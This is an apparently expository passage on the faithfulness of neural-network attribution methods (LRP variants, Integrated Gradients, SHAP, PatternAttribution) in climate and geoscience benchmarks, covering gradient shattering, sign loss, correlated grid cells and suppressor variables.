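The alpha-1-beta-0 rule can assign positive relevance to an input that lowers the output, even in a network with one hidden layer. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, give a reason to expect worse attributions in deeper networks.

Under this rule, each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below in shares that are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose every layer has two neurons. The left one passes 60% of its relevance to the left neuron below and 40% to the right one, and the right one does the opposite. If all the relevance starts on the left, the left neuron has 60% of it after one layer, 52% after two and 50.4% after three. If it all starts on the right, the left neuron has 40%, then 48%, then 49.6%, so the starting point hardly matters after three layers.

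Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every input vector into a multiple of the same vector. The layers near the output can then change only the overall size and sign of the attribution map, even though they determine the prediction.

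They confirmed the effect on image networks. For one photograph, the alpha-1-beta-0 maps for the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map but did little else. The z rule is not affected, because it allows negative shares.

The theory of Sixt and colleagues fits the results on the climate benchmark, although they didn't study it. Whether a pattern in the Atlantic raises or lowers the output depends partly on weights in the upper layers, and the rule loses that information as it works back toward the input. The theory also requires many layers, which is consistent with the absence of mixed signs in the linear model. The benchmark network has six hidden layers, all fully connected, and Sixt and colleagues expect convergence to be faster in fully connected layers than in convolutional ones.

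*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) criticises earlier theories of these methods because they describe known behaviour but predict nothing new. It proposes that the maps represent the input information the network uses, rather than a score for each input. The correlation of 0.58 with the absolute contributions is compatible with both accounts. Either way, the alpha-1-beta-0 rule is a poor choice for a climate regression in which some regions raise the forecast and others lower it.

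### Why the best methods stop at 0.8

If the network were a perfect copy of F, Integrated Gradients and occlusion would both score 1. The network's R² is 0.99, so an average score of 0.8 is surprisingly low.

Mamalakis and colleagues say that a score of 1 is out of reach because the network only approximates F. For occlusion, it is possible to show that this is the whole explanation. Let x′ be the input map with cell i set to zero. Occlusion gives the cell f(x) − f(x′), and its true contribution is F(x) − F(x′). The difference between the two is

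[f(x) − F(x)] − [f(x′) − F(x′)]

Both brackets are the network's prediction errors. Occlusion adds no error of its own, so its attribution for a cell is wrong only if setting that cell to zero changes the network's error.

An R² of 0.99 doesn't rule this out. If the 458 contributions were uncorrelated and about equally variable, the output's standard deviation would be √458, or about 21, times that of a single contribution. At that R², the network's typical error is a tenth of the output's standard deviation, so it would be about twice the size of a typical cell's contribution. Most of the error presumably cancels when occlusion subtracts one prediction from the other, but high accuracy on the output doesn't guarantee it.

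Correlated cells make the problem worse, because the network's slopes can be wrong in many neighbouring cells at once with little loss of accuracy. Consider an ocean made of eight uniform blocks, each with about 57 cells that always have the same anomaly and share the same true slope. The slopes vary between blocks with a standard deviation of 1. If the network's slope for each cell has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.75, the errors mostly cancel within a block. They account for only 0.75²/57, or 1%, of the output's variance, so R² is 0.99. An attribution map shows each cell's error separately, so its correlation with the true contributions is about 1/√(1 + 0.75²) = 0.8.

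Both numbers match the experiment, though I chose the size of the slope errors to make them match.

 

Real neighbouring cells are also less alike than those in the example, so training penalises such errors more heavily. The example shows only that the two scores can occur together without any fault in the attribution method.

Input×Gradient makes errors of its own wherever a local function bends between zero and the anomaly. If each cell has its own random break points and slopes, a rough calculation gives it an expected score of about 0.7 on a perfect copy of F, compared with 1 for Integrated Gradients. On the trained network, the two methods scored about the same, which suggests that the network smoothed over many of F's bends and that its response to most maps was close to a straight line from zero. If so, the benchmark barely tested the situation in which Integrated Gradients should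 have an advantage, and the tie is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on a network with sharper bends.

Comparisons between methods on the same network are more reliable than the scores themselves. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule and the z rule explained the same network, so its imperfect fit to F can't be why only one of them marked the Atlantic as positive.

The scores can't show how the network departs from F. It may have moved contributions between neighbouring cells, smoothed over the bends or learned interactions that F doesn't contain. Krell and colleagues later trained several networks on this kind of data. They also found imperfect agreement as R² approached 1, and they describe the effects of the network and the attribution method as hard to separate. All 100,000 scores in the 2022 experiment come from a single trained network, so they don't show how much the average would change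 if the network were retrained.

A score above 0.8 also does not necessarily indicate a better explanation. In the ocean of eight blocks, averaging the attributions within each block would remove most of the errors and bring the score close to 1. The averaged map would be closer to F but would describe the network less accurately, because the network gives those 57 cells different slopes.

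## Tests on convolutional networks with shapes and atmospheric rivers

The network in the sea surface temperature benchmark was fully connected, so a neuron in its first layer could combine cells from anywhere in the ocean. Many geoscience networks are convolutional, which lets them detect local patterns, such as the edge of a cloud or a band of moist air, wherever they occur. In their 2022 paper on the fidelity of attribution methods, Mamalakis and colleagues applied twelve methods to two convolutional networks. The first network solved an artificial task with known true contributions, and the second worked on simulated weather, where the true contributions are unknown.

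### Circles against squares

The artificial task uses images of 65 × 65 pixels that contain circular and square frames. The frames vary randomly in number, size and position but never overlap. A pixel is 1 if it belongs to a frame and 0 otherwise. The network classifies each image by which kind of frame covers more pixels, which is sometimes hard to judge by eye. The task imitates remote-sensing problems in which a network must identify clouds or weather fronts.

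The network has three pairs of convolutional and pooling layers, followed by three fully connected layers. A pooling layer shrinks the image by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The network has two output neurons, one for each answer, and a softmax function turns their values into likelihoods that add up to 1. After training on 450,000 images, the network classified just over 99% of 50,000 test images correctly.

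The ground truth for each pixel is its contribution to Y, the area of the square frames minus the area of the circular frames. Each pixel in a square frame contributes +1, each pixel in a circular frame contributes −1 and each background pixel contributes 0. If Y is positive, the correct answer is "squares". In one test image, two square frames cover 270 pixels and a circular frame covers 180, so Y = 90. The pixels of the squares support the answer and those of the circle oppose it. Without the circle, Y would be 270 and the network should be more certain.

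These signs apply when the baseline is a blank image. If the baseline already contained the circle, Y would rise from −180 to 90, and the squares would account for the whole change because the circle would be the same in both images.

Mamalakis and colleagues present Y as another additive function, but it isn't strictly additive because, as they acknowledge, whether a pixel counts as +1 or −1 depends on the shape of the frame around it. Y is additive over whole frames, since removing a square of 100 pixels always lowers Y by 100. Dividing those 100 equally among the pixels is a convention. A network might recognise squares by their corners, and a faithful attribution map of that network would then give the corners more than an equal share.

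The network also learns only the sign of Y, not its size. It would classify every image just as well if it compared the square roots of the two areas, but each pixel of the circle in the example would then contribute about 0.075 and each pixel of the squares 0.061. This difference matters very little, because the correlation between the resulting map and the official ground truth would still be above 0.99. The ground truth is therefore reliable about which frames support the answer, but less reliable about individual pixels within a frame.

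### Scores on the shapes

The table gives approximate pattern correlations with the true map for the example images, together with the three faults that Mamalakis and colleagues identified.

| Method | Pattern correlation | Noisy gradients | Loses signs | Ignores zero inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite LRP | 0.8–0.9 | no | no | yes |
| Composite LRP with flat rule | 0.7 | no | no | no |
| DeepSHAP | 0.5–0.6 | yes | no | no |
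| Integrated Gradients | 0.5–0.6 | yes | no | with a zero baseline |
| Input×Gradient and LRP z rule | 0.5–0.6 | yes | no | yes |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 | no | yes | no |
| LRP alpha-1-beta-0 and Deep Taylor | 0.1–0.2 | no | yes | yes |
| Gradient and Smooth Gradient | not comparable | yes | no | no |
| PatternNet | not comparable | no | yes | no |

Among the attribution methods, composite LRP consistently had the highest correlation over many test images, and the alpha-1-beta-0 rule had the lowest. The methods in the last two rows have no score because they estimate something other than attribution.

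If a method correctly gives zero to the background and its errors within the frames are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.55 means that about a quarter of the frame pixels have the wrong sign. At 0.85, about one in twenty does.

Background pixels make up 86% to 89% of the two main test images, and their true contribution is zero. This makes most of each image easy for some methods. Input×Gradient, for example, gets every background pixel right because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, which is zero.

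### Gradient shattering

The gradient maps were speckled, although the squares and circles mostly had the right signs. The gradient also vanished away from the frames, which makes sense because brightening an isolated pixel doesn't create a circle or a square. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute the speckle partly to *gradient shattering*, in which the gradients of deep networks become noise.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, showed the effect in networks simple enough to plot, with one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They calculated the gradient at 256 evenly spaced input values between −2 and 2. The gradient changed gradually from one value to the next with one hidden layer, like a random walk, but gradients at neighbouring values were practically unrelated with 24 layers, like white noise.

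This happens because ReLU neurons switch on and off. A gradient is a sum over the paths through the network whose neurons are all active. Suppose each of two inputs activates half of the neurons in every layer, and half of the neurons active for the first input are also active for the second. Each extra layer then halves the share of active paths that the two inputs have in common. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2ᴸ after L layers, which is 0.125 after three layers and about 0.001 after ten.

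In a shattered network, the slope at the input is a poor predictor of the slope a short distance away. This is a serious problem for Input×Gradient, which applies the slope at the input to the whole distance from the baseline. Integrated Gradients scored no better on the shapes, although averaging many slopes should help.

This explanation is uncertain. The theory describes untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The theory also compares gradients at different inputs, whereas a speckled map shows different gradients at neighbouring pixels of the same input. These two kinds of variation are probably connected in a convolutional network, because the same filters process neighbouring patches as slightly different inputs. But pooling could also cause speckle, since the gradient flows only through the largest value in each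 block. The shapes network has fewer than ten layers, so shattering is a plausible but unproven cause of the noise.

Smooth Gradient is meant to reduce noise, but its maps were mostly negative for the image with more squares and mostly positive for an image with more circles. The likely cause is the size of the added noise, which has a standard deviation of 1. In an image of zeros and ones, noise this large makes a background pixel brighter than a frame pixel about a quarter of the time. The method therefore averages gradients over images quite unlike any in the training data.

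#### What composite rules gain and lose

Composite LRP avoids most of the speckle without losing the signs, because the z rule sets the sign of each detected pattern in the upper layers and the alpha-1-beta-0 rule preserves that sign down to the pixels.

The shapes are close to an ideal case for composite LRP because each frame has one sign throughout and no two frames overlap. If evidence for and against the answer came from the same few pixels, composite LRP would discard some of it in the convolutional layers. A score of 0.8 to 0.9 on the shapes is therefore weak evidence that the method would do well on temperature maps in which contributions change sign from cell to cell. The sea surface temperature benchmark can't test this because its network has no convolutional layers.

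Adding a flat rule in the lowest layers blurred the map and lowered the correlation to about 0.7, but the method could then assign attribution to inputs of zero. Another drawback is that different variables at the same location, such as wind and moisture, get the same attribution, because the rule gives equal shares to everything a filter covers.

### Lost signs

The alpha-1-beta-0 rule and Deep Taylor gave identical maps, as the theory predicts, with positive attributions for all three frames. A map that gave 1 to every frame pixel and 0 to the background would have a correlation with the truth of 0.19 for the image with 270 and 180 pixels, and 0.14 for the second image, in which a circle of 342 pixels outweighs squares of 255. If the circles and squares had equal areas, the correlation would be zero. The methods' actual scores of 0.1 to 0.2 are therefore about what they would get by locating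 the frames without distinguishing positive contributions from negative ones.

Mamalakis and colleagues also examined why the network gave "squares", the answer it rejected, a low likelihood for the second image. The true contributions are the same as before with the signs reversed, so the squares are positive and the circle is negative. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule made all three frames negative because the network's value for "squares" was negative before the softmax. Someone who compared the two maps would conclude that the square frames were evidence for circles and against squares. Deep Taylor returned no map for the rejected answer, and composite LRP again came closest to the truth. Mamalakis and colleagues recommend explaining rejected answers routinely, which is good advice because it takes little effort and makes this fault easy to spot.

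PatternNet and PatternAttribution also lost the signs. They treat an input as a *signal*, which is relevant to the prediction, plus a *distractor*, which isn't. Suppose a network receives x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where the signal s and the distractor d vary independently. The network computes x₁ − x₂ = s, so it needs x₂ only to cancel the distractor.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution both use the training data to estimate how each input varies with the output. Here x₁ varies with the output and x₂ doesn't, so the direction of the signal is (1, 0). PatternNet multiplies the output by this direction to estimate the signal in the input. PatternAttribution also multiplies by the network's weights, which are 1 and −1. In a deep network, both methods repeat the calculation layer by layer.

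If s = 2 and d = 3, the inputs are (5, 3) and the output is 2. PatternAttribution gives (2, 0), while the true contributions relative to a zero baseline are (5, −3). Each attribution is correct by its own definition, but a method that omits the −3 will score lower on a benchmark that includes it.

On the shapes, PatternNet highlighted all three frames and some pixels away from them. PatternAttribution gave every frame a positive attribution for the winning answer. Its correlation of 0.4 is higher than a uniform map's would be, so it presumably gave larger values to the frames that supported the answer. Its different definition of importance may explain part of the low score, but doesn't obviously explain why it gave positive values to the opposing frames.

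### Blindness to zero inputs

Ignoring zeros helped several methods on the original images, where every zero pixel was background. To expose the fault, Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that frame pixels became 0 and background pixels became −1. They then adjusted the biases in the first layer to leave every prediction unchanged.

For a frame pixel with a slope of 2, Input×Gradient gives 2 × 1 = 2 before the shift and 2 × 0 = 0 after it. The attribution for a background pixel with the same slope changes from 0 to −2.

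The maps changed as this example suggests. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, and all the LRP rules except the flat version assigned zero attribution to the body of the frames, and most of them highlighted the perimeter. The perimeter probably stands out because background pixels there now have a value of −1 and the gradient is still nonzero. Training a new network on the shifted images gave very similar results, so the adjusted biases did not cause the change.

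The gradient, Smooth Gradient, PatternAttribution, DeepSHAP and composite LRP with the flat rule gave much the same maps as before the inputs were shifted. The shift doesn't change the gradients, and the flat rule doesn't use the pixel values. PatternAttribution and DeepSHAP depend on the training data, which shift along with the image.

Integrated Gradients ignores zeros only when its baseline is zero. With an image of −1s as the baseline, the frame pixel in the example correctly gets [0 − (−1)] × 2 = 2. In the early release of their paper, Mamalakis and colleagues listed Integrated Gradients among the methods that ignore zeros, but in the final version they limited this to a zero baseline.

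They suggest reading the affected maps as explanations relative to an image of zeros. But in the shifted data, every pixel in an image of zeros belongs to a frame. Few users would choose that as a baseline, and a user who wasn't thinking about baselines would conclude that the frames didn't matter.

### Counting atmospheric rivers

Atmospheric rivers are long, narrow bands of moist air. ClimateNet is a public collection of climate model snapshots in which experts have marked atmospheric rivers and tropical cyclones. Mamalakis and colleagues cut each snapshot into six segments and trained a second convolutional network to classify each segment as containing zero, one, or two or more rivers. The inputs were the eastward and northward winds at the 850 hPa pressure level, about 1.5 km above sea level, and the total water vapour in the column of air above each point.

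The network had eight convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. It was trained on 2,370 segments, while the shapes network had about 190 times as many examples. It classified 62% of the 366 test segments correctly, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Random guessing among the three classes would give 33%, although always choosing the most common class could do better if the classes were not equally common.

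Some of the errors may come from the labels. According to Radke, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining neural networks for detection of tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers*, ClimateNet covers only 219 separate moments in the simulation. Several experts labelled most of them, producing 459 labelled maps, and their labels for the same weather sometimes differed greatly. Mamalakis and colleagues describe their data as 456 days, but their 366 test segments correspond to 61 maps, the number of labelled maps in ClimateNet's test set. They therefore probably used several labelled versions of the same weather. If two experts count different numbers of rivers in a segment, the network's count can match only one of theirs, so even a perfect network would score below 100%.

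#### Six readings of one snapshot

Mamalakis and colleagues discuss one segment in detail. It contains two rivers, and the network correctly classified it as "two or more". The table describes the maps for the eastward wind and what a reader might conclude from each one alone.

| Method | What the map highlights | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Smooth Gradient, Input×Gradient, z rule, Integrated Gradients | Noise | The network has no coherent strategy |
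| PatternNet | All eastward winds | Any wind from the west matters |
| PatternAttribution | Mainly one river | The network missed the other river |
| Alpha-1-beta-0, Deep Taylor | Both rivers, positive values only | No winds counted against the answer |
| Composite LRP, DeepSHAP | Both rivers, more clearly | The network found both rivers |
| Composite LRP with flat rule | Both rivers, all variables combined | Wind and moisture mattered equally |

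These conclusions can't all be right, and without a true map nobody can be certain which are wrong. Two are unjustified whatever the network did. The alpha-1-beta-0 map would have no negative values even if strong winds elsewhere had counted against the answer, and the flat rule would give wind and moisture equal shares even if the network ignored one of them.

For the rejected answer of zero rivers, the gradient-based maps were again noise, while the other methods showed roughly the same patterns with opposite signs. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the network used wind features associated with the two rivers. They also say the experts' labels can't serve as ground truth, because the network might use information from outside the rivers. Their conclusion therefore depends on the highlighted regions looking reasonable, which is the kind of evidence the shapes benchmark was designed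 to replace. It also comes from only one correct prediction, and the network's error rate was 38%.

### How far the lessons carry over

Faults that follow directly from a method's formula, such as the alpha-1-beta-0 rule's loss of signs, apply to any network, accurate or not.

Methods that can't attribute anything to inputs of zero are, if anything, more troublesome for the weather data, because researchers standardise each variable by subtracting its mean. According to the means that Radke and colleagues list for ClimateNet, zero stands for 19.3 kg of water vapour per square metre, an eastward wind of 1.56 m/s or a northward wind of 0.27 m/s. These methods therefore can't attribute anything to air with average moisture or to nearly calm conditions.

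Radke and colleagues tested this on a related task in which a network marks the location of each river and cyclone. With standardised inputs, the points that the z rule marked as relevant to detecting rivers rarely had average moisture. They then retrained the network after adding 10 to every standardised value. The new network detected the features about equally well (its average overlap with the experts' labels was 37.8%, compared with 38.1% before), but the relevant points now clustered around average moisture. The original lack of relevant points there was therefore an artefact of the method.

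The shift doesn't really solve the problem, though. It moves the implicit baseline to ten standard deviations below the mean, which for water vapour is about −139 kg per square metre. It also puts most inputs close to 10, so if the z rule still behaves like Input×Gradient in this network, its map is roughly ten times the gradient, which is closer to sensitivity than to attribution.

It is much less clear what causes the noise here. Mamalakis and colleagues blame gradient shattering, since the river network is almost twice as deep as the shapes network. But the river network also had far less training data and was far less accurate. It may really have learned an erratic function, in which case a noisy map would be faithful and a smooth one would hide the problem. The shapes network's high accuracy made it reasonable to blame the methods for most of the noise, but the river network's 62% accuracy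 doesn't give the same assurance.

The results of Radke and colleagues also suggest that depth alone doesn't make the z rule useless. They applied it to two other convolutional networks trained on ClimateNet, and the maps highlighted bands of moist air for rivers and compact moisture peaks for cyclones. At least one of these differences may explain the clearer maps:

- Both networks have *skip connections*, which let information bypass some layers. Balduzzi and colleagues found that these make gradients much more resistant to shattering. For a 100-layer network with skip connections, their theory predicts a correlation of about 0.1 between the gradients at two typical inputs, and 0.7 if the layers' contributions are scaled down. Without skip connections it would be practically zero.
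- Radke and colleagues added up the maps for all the grid points in a river, typically more than 5,000, which would average out much of the noise.

They too judged the maps by physical plausibility, so their work shows that the z rule can produce a readable map for a deep network but does not show that the map is correct.

The ranking of methods didn't fully carry over from the shapes to the rivers either. On the shapes, DeepSHAP and Input×Gradient were about equally noisy and had the same correlation with the ground truth. On the rivers, DeepSHAP gave one of the clearest maps, while Input×Gradient gave noise.

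Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every problem. For convolutional networks they lean towards the two composite rules and DeepSHAP, and they advise looking at many methods together with their known faults in mind. Trusting the largest group of methods that agree wouldn't work, because in the atmospheric river example that group produced noise. Two of its five methods, Input×Gradient and the z rule, compute the same map, and the other three also rely on the network's gradients.

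## Correlated grid cells and accurate networks that learn something else

When grid cells are correlated, a network can often rely on one instead of another without losing accuracy. If Mamalakis and colleagues had trained a second network on the same ocean maps from different random starting weights, it would probably have predicted F about as well, but its attribution maps might have looked different.

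Neighbouring cells are correlated because weather systems and ocean currents are larger than a grid cell and warm or cool many cells together. Distant cells can also be correlated. El Niño, for example, changes winds far outside the tropical Pacific, which warms or cools other oceans. A finer grid makes the correlations between neighbours stronger, and stacking maps from several heights or dates adds more near-copies of the same information. A researcher could drop redundant variables from a table of a few dozen, but Krell and colleagues point out that dropping cells from a map would destroy the spatial patterns the network is supposed to learn from.

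Correlation between grid cells can cause an attribution method to describe the network incorrectly. It can also cause the network to rely on different cells from those that drive the real climate, so that even a correct description of the network is misleading about the climate. In the geoscience studies that Higgs and colleagues reviewed, researchers mention the problem or try to reduce it, but don't measure it. Krell and colleagues measured it on synthetic ocean data.

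### Why the data may not settle the division of credit

Suppose a target equals 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ plus random noise, where the anomalies x₁ and x₂ and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the typical error when an ordinary linear regression estimates the two slopes.

| Correlation between the cells | Samples | Error of each slope | Error of their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
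| 0.94 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.9996 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.9996 | 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.001 |

In the third row, one set of 1,000 samples might give slopes of 4.1 and −0.6, and another 1.9 and 1.6. Both regressions would predict almost equally well, because both pairs add up to 3.5. But when both anomalies are 1, the first regression's attribution map shows cell 2 lowering the forecast, and the second's shows cell 2 raising it. The samples determine the combined effect of the two cells very precisely but barely constrain how to divide it between them. A million samples contain enough of the small differences between the cells to show which one matters.

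### Nine oceans and 360 networks

Krell and colleagues made nine correlation matrices of increasing strength. Each blends the previous matrix with a matrix of ones, which represents an ocean where every cell always has the same anomaly:

Σᵢ = (1 − wᵢ) × Σᵢ₋₁ + wᵢ × (matrix of ones)

The weight w rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Because each step starts from the previous result, the effect compounds quickly.

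| Matrix | Weight left on the observed correlations | Cells with an observed correlation of 0 | Cells with an observed correlation of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.10 | −0.35 |
| Third | 50% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Sixth | 6% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Ninth | 0.04% | 0.9996 | 0.9995 |

From the sixth matrix on, the whole ocean warms and cools almost in unison. No real ocean does this, although neighbouring cells on a fine grid can be just as strongly correlated. The blending also turns negative correlations into positive ones, which removes the pattern, typical of El Niño, of some regions warming while others cool.

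For each of the nine matrices, they drew datasets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 maps and calculated the outputs with a randomly generated additive function. They then trained ten networks on each dataset, 360 in total, using the six-layer design of the original benchmark and varying only the random starting weights.

They explained each network's predictions for 100 training maps and 100 validation maps, using Input×Gradient, KernelSHAP and, as a check, the plain gradient. They calculated the pattern correlation between each attribution map and the true contributions, and between the maps from every pair of the ten networks. Each matrix had its own known function, so differences in results between matrices could come partly from the functions rather than the correlations.

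KernelSHAP needed by far the most computation of the three methods. Krell and colleagues tried 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 100,000 evaluations of the network per map. With 1,000 or 5,000, repeating the calculation changed the attributions, but with 10,000, or 720 million across all the maps and networks, they were stable. An exactly additive function would have needed far fewer, so the instability suggests that the trained networks had learned interactions that their known functions lack. The instability could also come from the way the software fits its regression.

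They also tried LIME but left it out of the analysis because its agreement with the true contributions was practically zero. They mention earlier criticism that LIME gives very different attributions when run twice on the same input, and that a variant, Faster-LIME, gave results comparable to SHAP elsewhere. The low score may have a simpler explanation. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* notes that, for a linear model, LIME's coefficients are roughly proportional to the model's slopes. If LIME was estimating slopes here too, it was measuring sensitivity, and even perfect sensitivities score near zero on this benchmark.

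### The average holds up but the spread grows

With 1,000 training maps, stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement between Input×Gradient and the true contributions, and at first raised it. Krell and colleagues suspect that strong correlations make the task easier, and the networks' predictions did improve. This makes sense because in a nearly uniform ocean, the output depends almost entirely on one number, the anomaly that all the cells share.

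However, the spread of the agreement increased, sharply so at the sixth matrix. Many attribution maps were closer to the truth than those for weakly correlated oceans, but some were much further from it. A scientist with one network and one prediction to explain cannot tell which kind of map they have, so the spread matters more to them than the average.

Larger training sets raised the average agreement and reduced its spread. With a million maps, agreement was consistently high at every level of correlation, and Krell and colleagues describe the KernelSHAP maps as nearly perfect. KernelSHAP behaved much like Input×Gradient throughout, and both were far closer to the true contributions than the gradient was.

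Climate scientists can't usually collect a million maps, and the monthly observational record is not much longer than the smallest dataset here. The synthetic outputs also contain no noise, so the network can learn something about the separate effects of neighbouring cells from even tiny differences between them. In a real seasonal forecast, unpredictable weather would mask many of these differences, so reaching the same agreement would probably take more data than this experiment used.

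Krell and colleagues also found that strong correlation spread the attributions over more cells. They take this as a sign that the networks learned more complex functions. Part of the change may come from the maps instead, because when all the anomalies are about the same size, no extreme ones produce a few very large attributions.

### Whether the networks or the methods are responsible

Krell and colleagues conclude that the spread comes mainly from differences between the networks and that the methods describe each network about as faithfully as before. They have two main pieces of evidence.

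One piece of evidence is a pair of faithfulness scores, which measure whether altering cells in the input changes the prediction as the attributions imply. As the correlations grew stronger, the scores rose slightly and then hardly changed. If the attributions had become less faithful to the networks, the scores should have fallen. KernelSHAP's scores were lower and more variable than those of Input×Gradient, but followed a similar pattern.

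The other evidence comes from superpixels, blocks of neighbouring cells that a method treats as one input. Krell and colleagues applied KernelSHAP to whole blocks and compared each block's attribution with the sum of its single-cell attributions. The two agreed with the true contributions almost equally well. Krell and colleagues argue that if correlations between neighbours had distorted KernelSHAP's attributions, treating the neighbours as one input should have changed the result.

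Neither test is very strong. One of the faithfulness scores is computed by setting 50 random cells to zero, which in a nearly uniform ocean produces a map unlike any the network was trained on. KernelSHAP also sets cells to zero, so the score largely compares one deletion procedure with another. Steady scores show that the attributions still match the network's response to unrealistic maps, but not necessarily its behaviour on realistic ones.

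The superpixel test would give nearly the same result for many networks, however correlated the cells are. Shapley values divide the joint effect of two cells equally between them. If both cells are in the same block, the block gets the whole effect, and if they are in different blocks, each block gets half. This is true whether we sum the values of the cells in each block or calculate one value for the whole block, so the two calculations can differ only when three or more cells have a joint effect.

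The conclusion is probably still right, for a reason that doesn't depend on these tests. With a baseline of zero, Input×Gradient and exact Shapley values depend only on the network and the input map, so correlations in the training data can change the attributions for a given map only by changing the network. If the same method produces different attribution maps for ten networks given the same input, the networks must differ. Input×Gradient could still become less accurate if correlated data led the networks to learn sharper bends, but KernelSHAP doesn't rely on a single slope and its results were similar.

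*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports similar evidence from networks trained on data from four online courses. Training five networks from different starting weights changed the importance scores much more than running the explanation method with five different random seeds. The study used counterfactual explanations, which look for a change to the input that would alter the prediction, so it supports the general point but not the specific result for attribution maps.

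Networks that compute 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 1.75x₁ + 1.75x₂ make noticeably different predictions only on maps where the two cells have noticeably different values. Such maps almost never occur if the cells are strongly correlated, so someone who cares only about realistic oceans could reasonably say that the two networks have learned the same thing.

### Retraining as a warning sign

A scientist with real data can't check attribution maps against the true contributions, but can train several networks and compare their maps. Krell and colleagues found that the more closely the ten networks' maps for an input matched one another, the closer they tended to be to the true contributions, and that this relationship was roughly linear. They suggest using disagreement between retrained networks, along with poor predictions, as a sign that the attributions may not reflect the real climate.

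When networks produce conflicting maps, at least some of the maps must be wrong, since at most one can match the true contributions. But maps that agree may also be wrong, because networks can share the same error. If a linear model starts with both weights at zero and trains by gradient descent on two identical cells, the weights receive the same update at every step. With true slopes of 3 and 0.5, both weights end at 1.75. Retraining the model from the same starting weights would produce the same incorrect map every time.

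The results suggest that shared errors occurred in the experiment too. If each map were the truth plus its own independent errors, the correlation between two networks' maps would be the square of their correlation with the truth, so maps that correlate at 0.8 with the truth would correlate at only 0.64 with each other. Krell and colleagues report instead that the correlations between maps and the correlations with the truth had similar distributions. If both correlations were 0.8, about 44% of the error variance would be common to all the networks, and retraining couldn't reveal it.

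Retraining also can't reveal an error that an attribution method repeats in every network. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule, for example, would lose the signs of the attributions in all ten networks.

The ten networks also had the same design. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) found in *XAI-TRIS* that networks with different designs could classify images with similar accuracy but produce very different attribution maps. Varying the design as well as the starting weights would be a harder test. There is also no general threshold for how much agreement is enough, because the linear relationship comes from one type of data. Krell and colleagues say this relationship needs testing on other datasets and designs.

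### Larger blocks

If the networks' attributions differ mainly in how they divide credit between neighbouring cells, summing the attributions over each neighbourhood should remove much of the difference. In the two-cell example, 3 + 0.5 and 1.75 + 1.75 both equal 3.5.

Krell and colleagues tested this with KernelSHAP on eight block sizes, from single cells to blocks of 8 × 8. They used only four of the ten networks for each dataset to limit computation. Agreement with the true contributions was substantially higher for 2 × 2 blocks than for single cells, and the improvement tended to be larger for the more strongly correlated oceans. Agreement between the networks followed much the same pattern. Krell and colleagues suggest using small blocks, such as 2 × 2 or 3 × 3, to get more stable explanations.

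They infer that the networks differ mostly within small neighbourhoods. The improvement alone doesn't establish this, because adding cells together also averages out unrelated errors. Suppose single-cell maps have a correlation of 0.8 with the truth, the four cells in each block have the same true contribution, and their errors are independent. Adding up the four cells would then raise the correlation to about 0.94, even if the networks never shifted credit between neighbours. A more direct test would check whether contributions that are too high in one cell tend to occur with contributions that are too low in neighbouring cells.

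Blocks also reduce detail. On this coarse grid, a 2 × 2 block near the equator measures about 2,200 by 2,500 km. With 8 × 8 blocks, only about a dozen cover the globe, so a single pattern correlation is a very noisy score. A finer grid would allow smaller blocks, but strong correlations might then extend over many more cells.

Square blocks can't help when a network shifts credit between distant regions, such as the tropical Pacific and the Indian Ocean. A researcher could group cells by correlation instead of location and calculate one Shapley value per group. Krell and colleagues object that this requires an arbitrary cutoff between correlated and uncorrelated cells. In their earlier work on a fog-forecasting network, the choice of groups could reverse the explanation, so it makes sense to report results for several block sizes.

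### Inputs that only remove noise

So far, an attribution has counted as correct if it matches a cell's contribution to the known function. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) disagree with this standard in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They argue that a method should mark an input as important only if the input is statistically associated with the target. They call this the *statistical association property*.

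The earlier model that computes x₁ − x₂ to cancel a distractor shows the difference. Suppose the signal is El Niño and the distractor is the global warming trend. The eastern Pacific, x₁, contains both, while a second region, x₂, follows only the trend. By itself, x₂ contains no information about El Niño, but the model needs it to remove the trend from x₁. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a *suppressor variable*.

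When the second region is warm, its contribution is negative, so a scientist who saw this on a map might wrongly conclude that warmth there weakens El Niño. Haufe and colleagues list the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP, LIME and SHAP among the methods that credit suppressors. The credit can be large, and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* describes cases in which the suppressor's weight is more than twice the informative input's. Methods that give this credit score better on deletion tests, because removing x₂ puts the trend back into the prediction and makes the prediction less accurate.

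Part of the disagreement is about what it means to change an input. If a researcher edits only x₂ in the data file, the model's output changes by the same amount. But if the planet warms by another degree, both inputs rise together and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues are thinking of the second kind of change when they question whether such a model "uses" x₂ at all.

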